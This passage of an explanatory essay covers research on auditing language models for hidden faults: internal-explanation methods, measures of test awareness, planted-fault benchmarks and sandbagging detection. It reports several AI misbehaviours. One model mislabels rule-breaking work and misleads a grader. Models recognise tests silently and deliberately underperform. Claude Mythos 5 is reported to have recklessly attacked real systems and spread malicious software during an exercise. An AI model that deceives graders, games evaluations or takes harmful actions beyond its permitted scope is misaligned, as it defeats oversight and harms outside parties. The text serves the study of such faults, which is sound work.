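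Internal evidence also made one fault look less like planned deception. Testers had rigged a calculation tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate analysis of sparse autoencoder features also showed this. The explanations referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead. In another audit, the model Claude Mythos Preview had broken a rule and labelled its work as following it. There, the explanations did describe an attempt to mislead a grader that the model's written reasoning never mentioned.

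The most important use was detecting when a model is aware of being tested. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence about ordinary use. The researchers took explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any of them referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although it never mentioned being tested. It showed awareness in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations with users. Awareness exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations by this measure, but in just one when the researchers counted only what the model wrote.

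Nobody can directly observe whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as it should. It tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model's activations towards test awareness and fell when they steered them away from it.

Counting a transcript if any of 50 points is positive could produce many false alarms. If each point had a 0.1% chance of one, about 5% of transcripts would be counted wrongly. False alarms are unlikely to be the full explanation, because the rate in ordinary conversations was under 1%, but those conversations also contain fewer words that suggest a test. The measure flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both were discussions about designing evaluations, so the tool was apparently detecting the subject of the conversation rather than a suspicion of being tested.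 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. The measure supports the conclusion that a model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it, but not the claim that Opus 4.6 suspected a test exactly 26% of the time.

### A fault nobody planted

In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. The prompts had said there was no internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic first suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

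Experiments on behaviour provided much of the evidence for this change. The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. When the researchers made the environment look more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it kept going unless the evidence was unambiguous.

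Internal evidence supported the same conclusion, but less clearly. In 234 actions, the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these (19%), natural language autoencoders produced explanations indicating that the environment was real. But the model was receiving data from real systems, so its activations could have reflected this even if it had not concluded that the environment was real. Anthropic says the internal evidence "weakly" suggests a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state. The company trusts written reasoning and follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

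Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. The auditors had the relevant human concepts but lacked a suitable test. The assessment describes the faults as recklessness and biased reasoning, which anyone can understand, and earlier audits had found milder forms of both. But the auditors had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. In a later test based on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

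### What planted faults cannot test

The main limitation of planted behaviours is that people have to think of them first. Researchers describe a fault in words, train a model to have it, and check whether an auditor can also describe it in words. Success shows that auditors using human concepts can find faults that people thought of, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can find faults that depend on concepts people don't have.

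Suppose a share q of all serious hidden faults are of kinds that people could have thought of, and audits find a fraction d of those. Nobody has measured how many of the others audits find, so the overall success rate D could be anywhere in the range

$$qd\ \le\ D\ \le\ qd+(1-q)$$

The best *AuditBench* result gives d = 0.58. If q is 0.9, D is between 52% and 62%, but if q is 0.5, D is between 29% and 79%. Testing more planted models would improve the estimate of d but would not narrow these ranges. Even d may not carry over to real models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with those that arise naturally.

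*AuditBench* offers weak evidence that a fault is easier to find when the model learned it from a written description. Tools that inspect a model's internals helped with some of the models trained on descriptions, but barely helped with those trained on examples. The descriptions may have tied the behaviour to concepts that already had names, though they could also have left other traces. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this kind of narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out.

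How much this matters depends on q. Convergence would raise q, because if capable models share our concepts, we should be able to describe most of their faults in our terms, as we could with Mythos 5. But we can't estimate q by counting the faults auditors have described, because nobody would have recorded the others.

### Flagging what is unusual

One proposed remedy is to look for unusual activity inside a model without deciding in advance what it means. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tests a version of this. It first finds features shared by a panel of reference models, then uses them to reconstruct the audited model's activations and keeps what is left over:

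$$r=h-Dz$$

Here z lists the strengths of the shared features, D converts them into the audited model's coordinates, and r is the part of the activation h that the shared features don't explain. A sparse autoencoder is then trained on r to find features that only the audited model has.

The method was tested on two models with three planted objectives, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, but the ranking compared text that showed the objective with text that didn't, so the researchers had to know the objective in advance. The passages that activated the feature also named the dessert, which made the feature easy to interpret. The experiment shows that the leftovers can contain a hidden objective, but not that an auditor could pick out a harmful feature among thousands of harmless differences, or understand one whose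 examples had no obvious theme. A more capable model would also differ from older reference models in many legitimate ways.

Audits of behaviour suggest that strangeness can be a useful warning but can also mislead. Treutlein and colleagues found that transcripts with high scores for "bizarre" behaviour contained many of the clearest examples of sabotage, so the scores helped the human auditor choose what to read even though they didn't identify the problem. But the team in the sandbagging exercise accused three harmless models, partly because the models had odd habits. Somebody still has to find out what caused the strange behaviour, and that step relies on human concepts.

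Natural language autoencoders also let auditors search without first listing the behaviours to look for, which is how they found the models' fixation on the user's native language. But the method captures only what fits into readable text, and its reconstruction scores of 0.6 to 0.8 leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained. In some early runs that skipped the initial training on summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. This shows that accurate reconstruction doesn't by itself favour descriptions people can read. It isn't evidence of alien concepts, because the two networks may have developed a private code.

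Developers may be able to remove some hidden behaviours without identifying them. In the sandbagging exercise, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term safeguard. It was less useful for detecting sandbagging, because some harmless models improved too. It also requires a correct answer, which people may not have for tasks beyond their ability.
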